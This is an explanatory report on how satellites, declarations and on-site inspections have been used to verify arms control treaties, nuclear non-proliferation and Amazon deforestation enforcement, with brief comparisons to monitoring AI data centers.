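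The Soviet Union also used its heavy bomber airframes for tankers and patrol planes, so the treaty relied on "functionally related observable differences" to tell the aircraft apart. A new variant could stay out of the bomber count only if a visible feature, such as the absence of bomb-bay doors, showed that it could not do a bomber's job. A different coat of paint would not qualify, because it does not affect what the plane can do.

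Missile performance was the hardest to check. During a test flight, a missile transmits telemetry, a stream of radio data on its acceleration, fuel use and release of warheads. American ships, aircraft and ground stations recorded the Soviet signals, and analysts used them to work out how much each missile could lift. SALT II allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where doing so impeded verification, which left each side to judge what the other needed to know.

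The SS-25 missile showed how badly this could work. The treaty allowed each country one new type of intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on another. It described the SS-25 as a modernized version of the older SS-13, which was legal if features such as the weight it could lift changed by no more than 5%. The United States said the change was greater. But the Soviet Union had encrypted much of the telemetry that could have settled the dispute, and the Reagan administration charged it with a second violation for doing so.

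### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Many were carried on trucks that could be moved at night and parked under trees, so satellites could not count the missiles reliably. The two governments therefore exchanged lists of every missile and its location. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the totals and then watched almost 2,700 missiles being destroyed.

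That left the possibility of secret production. A factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the legal SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in closed canisters. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the factory and monitored its gate around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how the Americans devised a sensor that could tell which missile was leaving without revealing the SS-25's technical details.

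The United States could also request a display at a Soviet SS-25 base of its choice, up to six times a year. Within six hours, the crews had to open the garage roofs and drive the launchers into the open so that the United States could check by satellite that no SS-20s were among them.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in July 1991, applied similar measures to long-range weapons. It required each side to declare its launchers, give mobile missiles individual serial numbers and keep road-mobile launchers inside small listed areas except during announced movements. It also banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required the two sides to exchange their recordings.

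These declarations made the photographs much more informative. If the Soviet Union had declared nine launchers at a base, a satellite image showing ten there revealed a breach. So did an image of a single launcher in a forest where nobody had announced an exercise. Analysts no longer needed to estimate the whole Soviet force to find a discrepancy. A launcher kept hidden could still escape notice, but it would need missiles, and inspectors were counting those at the factory gate, so a country would have needed a secret factory as well as secret bases to cheat on a large scale.

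Inspectors could also look inside missiles to check the number of warheads. They chose a missile at a base, and the host first covered its warheads to hide their design. This closed much of the gap left in 1972.

### What ended with New START

New START, which took effect in February 2011, no longer stationed inspectors at factories. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each side could make 18 inspections a year and received new data on the other's forces every six months, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

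Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year, but without verification. The two countries' commitment under the treaty not to interfere with each other's satellites also lapsed.

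The three years between suspension and expiry show roughly what satellites and other national technical means can do alone. The State Department still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it was less certain about warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes its finding that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during 2024. An inspection could have checked the number of warheads on a chosen missile.

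That uncertainty matters more now that the caps no longer apply. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded its existing missiles and bombers with as many warheads as they can carry. Much of that increase would be inside silos and submarine tubes, where satellites would detect little change.

### Access that reassures and exposes

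Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are hard to agree on because they usually reveal more than whether a country is complying, including weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage worth breaking the agreement for. No agreement is possible if the access needed to deter cheating would also give the inspecting side that advantage.

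Their model shows what sets the minimum. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a country will keep to an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms program succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the joint benefit of the agreement, G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

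With S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, in arbitrary units, monitors must detect at least a third of unfinished attempts if a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period. If that chance rises to 20%, they must detect almost 88%. Monitors therefore need far more access for weapons that a country can build quickly than for those that take years.

The missile treaties fit this account fairly well. The silos and radars covered by the 1972 agreements were slow to build, so verification did not require inspectors. Mobile missiles did require them, but an early American proposal for inspections "anytime, anywhere" failed. The Soviet military feared for its secrets, and American officials then realized that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own defense plants either. The Americans settled for narrower access and the sensor at Votkinsk.

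But the sensor explains only part of the Soviet change of mind. Coe and Vaynman report that Gorbachev's circle came to believe the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Inspectors would have found much the same in 1983 as in 1987, so the change was largely in how dangerous the leaders thought inspections were. This makes the theory better at explaining past agreements than at predicting new ones.

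The dispute over nuclear tests fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation less well. They believe that domestic opponents can block arms control mainly because fear of exposure rules out the monitoring that would satisfy those opponents. Yet by 1987 Moscow was offering to let Americans measure explosions at its test site, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that calibrated seismometers could then do about as well as equipment beside every bomb. The Reagan administration still asked for on-site measurement of all tests above 50 kilotons. It also thought further limits on testing were against American interests, so it had little reason to accept a less intrusive method.

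The end of New START supports their argument more directly. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he accused Western specialists of helping Ukraine attack the bases of Russia's strategic bombers and objected that the same countries now wanted to inspect such sites. Daley expects a similar conflict over access to AI data centers that also do military work.

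## 1991 to 2026: nuclear programs that satellites missed, misread or found

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is harder to verify than the missile treaties, whose two parties admitted having the weapons and argued about the number. All NPT members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise to have no nuclear weapons, so verification means judging whether a country is hiding a program it says does not exist. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material that members declare. To find undeclared sites, governments and the agency have combined satellite images with defectors' accounts, intelligence reports and samples from the ground, with mixed results.

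### Missed: Iraq's enrichment plant and India's tests

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and in the 1980s IAEA inspectors visited its research center at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They found all the declared material in place. But Iraq was also secretly building a plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, to enrich uranium, raising its share of the isotope uranium-235 until it could fuel a bomb. The plant used electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions. The lighter uranium-235 ions turn more tightly than the rest and land in a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as wasteful, and Western analysts were looking for centrifuges, the modern alternative.

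American satellites photographed Iraq's Tarmiya site before the 1991 Gulf War, but analysts did not recognize it as a uranium enrichment plant. It had no security fence because it was inside a larger military zone. It also seemed to lack the power supply that enrichment needs, because the electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometers away. The American target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

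After the war an Iraqi defector described the program to American officials. Satellite images showed crews moving large metal discs. On 28 June 1991, inspectors acting on this intelligence photographed trucks carrying separator parts near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads. Iraq admitted the program nine days later. Satellites helped track the equipment once analysts knew what it was.

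India's nuclear tests of May 1998 also took the US government by surprise. India had never joined the NPT and the tests broke no treaty, so this was a failure of warning, not of verification. In late 1995 satellite images had shown test preparations at the same desert site, Pokhran, and the American ambassador had raised them with Indian officials. India postponed the test, and its engineers learned what the Americans were looking for. In 1998 they worked mostly at night, returned heavy equipment to its usual place by morning and wore army uniforms.

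India's nuclear tests in May 1998 surprised the United States only partly because India had concealed its preparations. India's new governing party had openly promised to make the country a nuclear power, but American officials assumed it would not test. A review by the retired admiral David Jeremiah criticized that assumption and the shortage of analysts to study satellite images. American newspapers reported that satellites had photographed the final preparations hours before the first explosions, but nobody examined the pictures in time. Seismometers around the world recorded the tests of 11 May, which India announced itself, but the international monitoring network did not detect two much smaller tests that India announced on 13 May.

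### Misread: a truck at an Iraqi depot

In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, showed the UN Security Council satellite images of Taji, an Iraqi munitions depot, and said that four of its bunkers held chemical weapons. His evidence was a truck, which analysts had identified as a decontamination vehicle kept there in case of a leak, and a guarded building beside a bunker. In a later image the truck and the guarded building were gone and UN inspectors were arriving, which Powell presented as proof of a clean-up.

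Guards and trucks are common at munitions depots. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the council nine days later that the two images were taken several weeks apart and that the munitions movement could just as easily have been routine. A US presidential commission later found that when analysts reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites during 2002, the United States had also begun photographing those sites more often. More photographs of a busy depot will show more trucks even if the traffic stays the same.

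The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the American-led invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. At Taji, analysts had inferred the presence of chemical weapons that did not exist from a sign that is also common at ordinary sites. Using rooftop chillers to identify secret data centers carries the same risk, because many other buildings have them.

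### Found, usually with outside help

Syria built a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates in the early 2000s. Its builders hid the distinctive shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and piped cooling water underground from the river instead of using a cooling tower. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli aircraft destroyed it that September.

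Syria then cleared the rubble and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors, who got access only in June 2008, still found particles of processed uranium there. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz, which the group thought was a fuel factory. Outside experts then bought satellite images, which showed large underground halls under construction, and judged that the site was a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. Inspectors confirmed this in February 2003. The images did not prove a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new plant only six months before bringing in nuclear material.

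Iran dug a second enrichment plant, Fordow, into a mountain near the city of Qom. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009, four days after Iran had told the IAEA that it was building a new plant. Their intelligence agencies had been watching the site for some time. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant. The date mattered because Iran claimed that in March 2007 it had stopped applying a rule on early notice of new plants. But the IAEA was able to check Iran's account years later by buying archived commercial satellite images, which showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

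Outside researchers found new missile sites in China using satellite images alone. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth, working with colleagues at the Middlebury Institute in California, searched desert regions for the kind of silo dome already seen at a Chinese missile training area, and found a field of about 120 silos near Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists reported another field near Hami a few weeks later. In November the Pentagon confirmed that China was building at least three silo fields, after some Chinese commentators had suggested that the sites were wind farms. The images did not show how many of the silos would hold missiles.

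Conditions for that search were unusually good. The silos stood about three kilometers apart in a regular pattern in open desert, and the researchers already had pictures of a similar site. China was not breaking a treaty and took few steps to hide the overall layout. Syria's reactor, by contrast, was a single disguised building, and analysts who had satellite images of it still needed a photograph from inside to identify it.

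### How Iraq changed the inspectors' powers

Inspectors in Iraq had little authority to investigate undeclared sites, so better images alone would not have solved the problem. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the discovery of Iraq's program drove governments to strengthen the inspection system. In February 1993 the IAEA's board looked at American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon, and the agency demanded to inspect the sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

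In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. A country that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country. If the government says it cannot provide access to a location, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions another way, for instance at a neighboring site.

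Declarations make satellite images more useful, as they did under START. An IAEA analyst can compare a country's list of buildings with a recent image, and inspectors can visit any building missing from the list. Samples they take there may contain traces of uranium even after the equipment has gone. Baker compares this approach to pooled medical testing, in which a cheap test with many false positives flags cases for a more reliable and expensive one.

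The agency's own search for undeclared sites remains limited. Baker concludes that it finds them mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and that these tips appear to be irreplaceable. In countries that have not accepted the protocol, the agency has too little access to report that no undeclared facilities exist. Syria had not accepted it when Israel bombed the reactor. Iran applied it provisionally for two periods and stopped in February 2021.

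### Iran without inspectors

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to the bombed sites since. A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, made access even harder. The IAEA has therefore had to rely heavily on satellite images to monitor Iran's nuclear program.

The IAEA's main concern is a stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% typical of weapons. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms when the bombing began, of which about 265 kilograms would be uranium-235. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon, so the stock could yield about ten if Iran enriched it further. Critics whom Baker cites believe that a weapon needs only between an eighth and a half of the IAEA's figure.

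According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency dated the figure of 440.9 kilograms to 13 June 2025 in its September 2026 report and said it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

Satellite images have provided some clues to where Iran keeps its highly enriched uranium. One taken before the June 2025 war showed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan, according to Particle News, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) believes they held the material. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's best estimate is that most of the stock is still at the Isfahan complex. In February 2026 the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in the tunnels, ThePrint reported.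 It had also seen "regular vehicular activity" around an entrance in commercial satellite images, according to PBS. By June a diplomatic source was reporting "no more movement" at Isfahan and Natanz since the second war began, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

None of this establishes where the uranium is. A vehicle outside a tunnel could be carrying uranium or building materials. A quiet entrance could mean that the uranium is still inside or that Iran moved it earlier. If one truck could take 18 containers into the mountain, a few trips between satellite passes could remove a large part of the stock. Images are much better evidence of changes to the tunnels. Space War also cites a CNN analysis of satellite images that found Iran had reopened 50 of 69 bombed entrances at 18 underground missile bases.

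Another site at Isfahan shows that a declaration is of little use without an inspection. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 that it had a new enrichment plant there, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the Israeli strikes began. In a report dated 13 November 2026, the agency said it "does not know" the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Since the bombing, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026. In June, the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), a Washington research group, had already described a near-total loss of monitoring.

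Iran's stated reason for refusing is close to the fear of exposure that Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to inspections. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening to attack Iranian nuclear facilities. It also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on the program and asked for assurances that nobody would misuse what inspectors learned. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

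### How much a record without known failures proves

Baker reviewed three kinds of verification system and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used version of each. Those versions were IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, INF and START treaty inspections, and the global network of about 300 stations used to detect nuclear tests. As far as anyone knows, at most a few countries had attempted a serious violation under any of these systems, and the systems had detected every attempt. Weaker predecessors did fail, as the earlier IAEA safeguards did in Iraq.

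A few detections in a row are weak statistical evidence that a monitoring system is reliable. A system that misses 63% of attempts still has a 5% chance of catching three out of three, so three straight detections cannot rule out a miss rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 10% would take 29 attempts, all of them detected. The calculation also assumes that every attempt eventually comes to light. Violations that nobody has discovered are also misses, but they do not appear in the record.

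At the start of 1991, before inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear program, the IAEA had never found a country in breach of its safeguards agreement. A study written then could have reported no known major failure, even though Iraq had been working on enrichment for years.

Baker says the Additional Protocol is "nearly untested" against secret weapons programs. He knows of no country that tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear fuel while under the protocol. That could mean the protocol deters cheating, or that governments planning to cheat don't accept it. Iran is the one partial exception he identifies, because it carried out some undeclared nuclear activities while applying the protocol. The agency detected them but could not establish the details.

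No country is known to have acquired nuclear weapons while it was a member of the NPT, and an arsenal would be hard to hide for decades because it would need large plants, many employees and possibly a test. According to Baker, no country has tried to divert enough material for a weapon from a facility under IAEA safeguards. Both findings concern systems that combine inspectors, declarations and intelligence, so they provide little evidence about what satellites could achieve alone.

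### Who controls the images

The IAEA and most outside researchers depend on images that companies sell and can quickly stop supplying. Early in the second Iran war, in 2026, the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 96 hours, and on 10 March it extended the delay to two weeks (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*, in The Spokesman-Review, reported that Planet and its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, both said no government had ordered these first limits.

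On 4 April Planet told customers that it would withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The company backdated the restriction to 9 March and offered to release images case by case for urgent needs. Governments had long had a legal power, known as shutter control, to stop companies from distributing images, but had rarely used it, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In this case Planet acted on a request. The US government's requests carry great weight because it is these companies' largest customer, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

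The stated purpose was to keep Iran from using the images to target troops, a serious concern in a war. But the restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, and they removed a check on the American government's statements. On 2 March, before the limits tightened, CNN published an image of a smoking operations center in Kuwait where a drone had killed six American service members. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had not yet released details of the attack.

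In early July Planet released about 250,000 of the withheld images, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026), which allowed analysts to assess damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Militarnyi reported in late November that Planet had only partly restored access to its Middle East images. Late images can still help historians and courts, as the old pictures of Fordow helped the IAEA, but they are much less useful for stopping a violation that takes weeks.

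Journalists found a partial substitute during the blackout. The *Washington Post* surveyed 15 American military sites and counted at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). It started from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against much coarser images from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite mission.

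Such checks are necessary because a government can alter or misdate the images it releases. In 2014 Russia blamed Ukraine for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and published satellite pictures as evidence. Investigators compared the vegetation in the pictures with that in commercial images and concluded that the pictures were weeks older than Russia claimed.

Buying from several countries would make a blackout less likely. Militarnyi reports that Chinese companies quickly offered images of places that American companies had stopped covering. But other governments can restrict images too. The radar satellite company Iceye is based in Finland, which is subject to the European Union's export controls. Kelevitch reports that by 13 July those controls had also delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request. The non-interference clauses of 1972 would not have prevented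 any of this, because they allow a party to ask its own companies to stop selling images.

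## 1988 to 2012: Brazil links satellite alerts to fines and embargoes

Brazil uses satellites to police its own territory, so it avoids some of the problems of nuclear verification. It needs no other country's consent to send inspectors, and it can punish the people they catch. Forest clearing is also hard to conceal, since a new pasture stays visible for years. Even so, Brazil had measured deforestation in the Amazon by satellite for about sixteen years before 2004, when it found a way to act on the images quickly and began using them to direct inspectors. Annual clearing fell from 27,772 square kilometers that year to 4,571 in 2012, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall was due to the satellites.

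### A yearly measurement and a rapid alert

The National Institute for Space Research (INPE), under Brazil's science ministry, runs two monitoring systems for the Amazon. PRODES has measured the area cleared each year since 1988. It counts only clear-cutting, the complete or nearly complete removal of the forest, and its year runs from August to July. Analysts have traditionally used images from the dry season, when clouds are fewest, and INPE's *Nota tecnica PRODES 2024 consolidada* (2025) gives 1 August as the reference date.

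The results were slow to appear. According to INPE's *Monitoramento da Cobertura Florestal da Amazônia por Satélites* (2008), analysts needed about 215 images to cover the region. They first processed the 85 that covered the areas where about 90% of the previous year's clearing had happened, and published an estimate in December. The final figure followed in the first half of the next year. Trees felled in August 2007 therefore first appeared in a published total in December 2008, by which time cattle could be grazing on the land.

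DETER, which INPE launched in 2004, is faster but less detailed than PRODES. Each pixel of its main sensor, MODIS, covers 6.25 hectares, the size of the smallest clearing PRODES counts. DETER's minimum was 25 hectares, or four pixels.

| | PRODES | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Main satellites | Landsat, CBERS | Terra (MODIS sensor), CBERS-2B |
| Pixel width | 20 to 30 meters | 250 meters |
| Return interval | 16 to 26 days | 1 to 5 days |
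| Smallest clearing | 6.25 hectares | 25 hectares |
| What counts | clear-cutting | clear-cutting and visible damage to the forest |
| Results | yearly | every 15 days, and every weekday from 2011 |

INPE checked a sample of DETER alerts from 2007 and 2008 and found that 38% pointed to clear-cut land and 48% to degraded forest. It could not confirm the other 14%. Alerts for degraded forest were useful to inspectors because clearing often takes several years. Loggers remove the valuable trees first, and ranchers then sow grass among the remaining ones and burn the area repeatedly. An alert partway through leaves time to save some of the forest, but the damage is hard to see in satellite images until about half the canopy has gone.

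Most of the clearings that DETER found were illegal. About 2.9 million of the Brazilian Amazon's 4.2 million square kilometers are protected areas, indigenous lands or public forest with no assigned use, where almost all clearing is illegal. Private landowners may clear at most 20% of their property, and only with a permit. Government officials put the illegal share of clearing above 90%. An inspector following an alert was therefore far more likely to find an offense than an analyst would be when searching millions of buildings for a few hidden data centers.

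But alerts were a poor guide to the total area cleared. In 2011 they showed a rise of about 30%, while the annual PRODES rate fell. INPE's director, Gilberto Câmara, explained that cutting that year had been concentrated in large areas, according to IHU (2011). DETER detects large clearings best. Early PRODES estimates could also be wrong. In December 2008 INPE estimated that year's clearing at 11,968 square kilometers and said such estimates had a 5% margin of error. The final figure was 12,911 square kilometers, about 8% higher.

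### From an image to a seized tractor

Suppose a rancher began felling 40 hectares of public forest in 2008, about six MODIS pixels. Technicians at INPE would first exclude clouds and any land PRODES had already mapped as cleared. They would then compare the new image with an earlier one, using software that estimated the land cover in each pixel, and mark the change on the next 15-day map. INPE would send the map and the coordinates of each alert to IBAMA, the federal environmental police.

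IBAMA had to choose which alerts to follow up. It has about 30 offices in the Amazon, and a field team may need a helicopter or a state police escort. Officers who find evidence of illegal clearing almost always issue a fine. Ferreira da Silva Filho (2022), in *Essays in Public Economics*, puts the usual amount at about 1,000 euros per hectare, which would be 40,000 euros for this rancher. Officers can also embargo the land, which bars its owner from using it commercially, and seize or destroy timber and equipment. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

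Before DETER, IBAMA relied on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline, and its teams usually arrived after the clearing was over. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) explains why this weakened the penalties. Land titles are often disputed or missing, which makes it hard to prove later who did the clearing. Many offenders never paid their fines. Destroying a rancher's tractor imposed an immediate financial loss, but tractors are expensive, so their owners move them as soon as the work is done.

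Ferreira da Silva Filho's data from 2011 to 2020 show that speed helped modestly. About 8% of fines came with a seizure of equipment. The share was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher when IBAMA issued the fine in the same month as an alert, but this advantage had disappeared by the third month. About nine in ten prompt fines still came without a seizure, probably in some cases because the enforcement team arrived too late. Assunção and colleagues found that cloudy months led to fewer fines about two months later, which suggests that IBAMA often took weeks to issue a penalty after an alert.

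### Lists, loans and soybeans

DETER was part of an action plan the government launched in 2004 to coordinate its ministries and agencies against deforestation. The plan also greatly expanded the protected areas. This made it easier to use monitoring to enforce the law, because a farmer can get a permit to clear part of a private property but would find it much harder to claim that a clearing inside a reserve is lawful.

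In January 2008 the government published a list of 36 priority municipalities with rising deforestation, and soon extended it to 43. These municipalities accounted for 46% of all clearing in the Amazon, according to *Estimating the Value of Near-real-time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation* (Mullan, West and colleagues, 2023). The government chose them using PRODES data, so the slower system also supported enforcement. Landowners there faced more inspections, tighter limits on clearing permits and restricted access to rural credit. Because some of these measures applied to a whole municipality, law-abiding farmers had a reason to object to their neighbors' clearing.

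Assunção and Rocha (2014), in *Getting Greener by Going Black*, estimate that the list prevented 11,218 square kilometers of clearing between 2008 and 2011, about 35% of what would otherwise have happened. Assunção, McMillan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Environmental Targeting in the Amazon Rainforest*, put the reduction at 43%, and another study cited by Mullan and colleagues puts it at 13 to 36%. Much of the effect probably came through IBAMA's enforcement, because being on the list had no clear additional effect when Assunção, Gandour and Rocha accounted for enforcement separately.

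Also in 2008, the government began requiring applicants for rural credit in the Amazon to prove that they had a valid claim to their land and were complying with environmental rules. Subsidized loans pay for much of Brazil's farming, so the rule could hurt landowners whom no inspector had visited. It also gave banks a role in enforcement.

Private companies added their own sanction. In 2006 the main soybean traders agreed to the Soy Moratorium, a pledge not to buy soy grown on newly cleared Amazon land. They later set the cutoff date for clearing at 2008. Large meatpackers made a similar promise about cattle in 2009. A trader can compare a satellite map with a farm's boundaries and refuse the crop without proving who cut down the trees.

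The moratorium seems to have had less effect on total clearing than its reputation suggests. According to Mullan and colleagues, a 2020 study by Heilmayr and colleagues found a small reduction, and other research on the soy and cattle pledges found none. One reason is that little of the cleared land was used directly for soy. Pasture covered 63% of it, and crops of all kinds covered 6%. Farmers could also comply with the pledge by planting soy on existing pasture. Ranchers could then move their cattle to newly cleared forest elsewhere, a shift that a satellite check of soy fields would not reveal.

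### Explaining the fall

The annual rates show how quickly clearing declined. They are from INPE's presentation *Divulgação da estimativa da Taxa de Desmatamento por Corte Raso do PRODES* (2012), except the final 2012 figure, which is from ((o))eco's *Confirmado o menor desmatamento da história na Amazônia*.

| Year to July | Square kilometers cleared | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 27,772 | action plan begins |
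| 2005 | 19,014 | DETER in an experimental phase |
| 2006 | 14,286 | DETER in regular use |
| 2007 | 11,651 | soy traders' pledge |
| 2008 | 12,911 | priority list, credit rule |
| 2009 | 7,464 | |
| 2010 | 7,000 | meatpackers' pledge |
| 2011 | 6,418 | |
| 2012 | 4,571 | |

Clearing fell by almost 84% over the eight years. More than a third of that decline came in the first year, when DETER was still experimental. About 70% of it had happened by July 2007, before the government published the priority list or changed the credit rules. Those two measures may explain why clearing kept falling after 2008, but not why it started to fall.

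Lower farm prices may also explain part of the fall in deforestation. People clear the Amazon mainly to raise cattle, grow crops or claim land they expect to become valuable, so clearing is less profitable when beef and soybeans are cheap. Mullan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Assunção and others that attributed nearly half of the clearing avoided between 2005 and 2009 to weaker economic conditions for agriculture. All the measures the government introduced would then together account for roughly the other half.

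Separating these causes with national totals is hard because prices and policies changed at about the same time. A simple comparison of municipalities can make inspections look useless or even harmful, because IBAMA sends more inspectors to places with more clearing. Assunção, Gandour and Rocha needed something that changed the number of inspections in a municipality but had no other effect on how much forest people cut down.

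### Clouds as a natural experiment

They used cloud cover, which DETER's optical sensors could not see through. INPE issued no alerts for land under cloud, so IBAMA was less likely to send a team there. Some municipalities were cloudier in one year than in another. If weather affected clearing in no other way, those differences would be almost like an experiment that assigned inspections at random.

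The three economists studied 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016. They had no records of where IBAMA sent its teams, so they used the number of deforestation fines as a measure of enforcement. PRODES supplied the area cleared. This mattered because DETER's own alerts would have made cloudy places look less deforested than they were. In simplified form, the method has two steps:

fines this year = β × cloud cover this year + controls

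clearing next year = δ × fines predicted by the first equation + controls.

The controls include rainfall, temperature, crop and cattle prices, and the area that PRODES could not observe. The equations also allow for permanent differences between municipalities and for changes that affected the whole Amazon in a given year.

β came out at about −9.7, so when DETER cloud cover rose by ten percentage points, a municipality received about one fewer fine. The average was 10.5 a year. δ was −0.05, which means that each additional fine reduced the next year's clearing by about 5%. Assunção and colleagues conclude that increasing enforcement by half would cut a municipality's clearing by 25%. A simple comparison of fines and clearing, without the clouds, showed no effect at all.

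The estimate of 25% is imprecise. Converting its 95% confidence interval in the same way gives a range from about 2% to 50%. The link between clouds and fines was also barely strong enough for the method. A statistic that measures this strength was 10.1, just above the common rule-of-thumb threshold of 10, and it fell to around 9 in several of the alternative versions. When the link is weak, the usual confidence intervals can be too narrow.

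The method would also fail if clouds affected clearing other than through enforcement. Rain, for instance, makes felled trees harder to burn. The controls for rainfall and temperature address this, but the Amazon has few weather stations and the measurements are rough. Another risk is that PRODES also uses optical images, so forest cleared under cloud in one year might be recorded as cleared only in the next. Cloudy years would then appear to cause later clearing even if inspectors had no influence. The main equation controls for PRODES's blind spots only in the year of the clearing, not the year before.

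The best answer to these objections is a test using older data. Before DETER existed, clouds already affected rain and PRODES images, but they could not block DETER's alerts. From 2002 to 2004, NASA's cloud records show no significant link between cloud cover and the following year's clearing, except in one year, when cloudier places had less clearing. From 2006 onward, more clouds were consistently followed by more clearing. Future cloud cover also had no significant relationship with present clearing, as one would expect if clouds increased clearing by keeping inspectors away.

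*DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019), an earlier version of the study, found that when one municipality received more enforcement, clearing also fell in neighboring municipalities instead of moving there. Landowners in those municipalities may have expected enforcement to reach them next.

The 2019 version also found no sign that enforcement reduced farm output. If anything, production was higher in the year after a municipality received more fines. An undated early draft, *Command and Control*, had found no effect, so the evidence that output rose is weaker than the evidence that it didn't fall. Both results could reflect farmers getting more from land they had already cleared. But the data cover only formal production, so a family that had to stop farming an illegal plot would not appear in them.

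The study does not show whether the fines themselves stopped people from clearing, because inspectors also seized equipment and their presence may have had wider effects. Araujo, Possebom and Setti (2025) used cloud cover in a similar way in *DETERring more than Deforestation* and found that enforcement based on DETER also reduced homicides. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the state's arrival in places where it had been largely absent.

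### From 450 to 42,000 square kilometers a year

Assunção and colleagues used their results to estimate what would have happened without DETER. They calculated that if fines in each municipality had stayed at their 2002 to 2004 average, people would have cleared 279,000 square kilometers of forest from 2007 to 2016, instead of the 69,500 that PRODES recorded, and that with no fines at all the total would have been 338,000.

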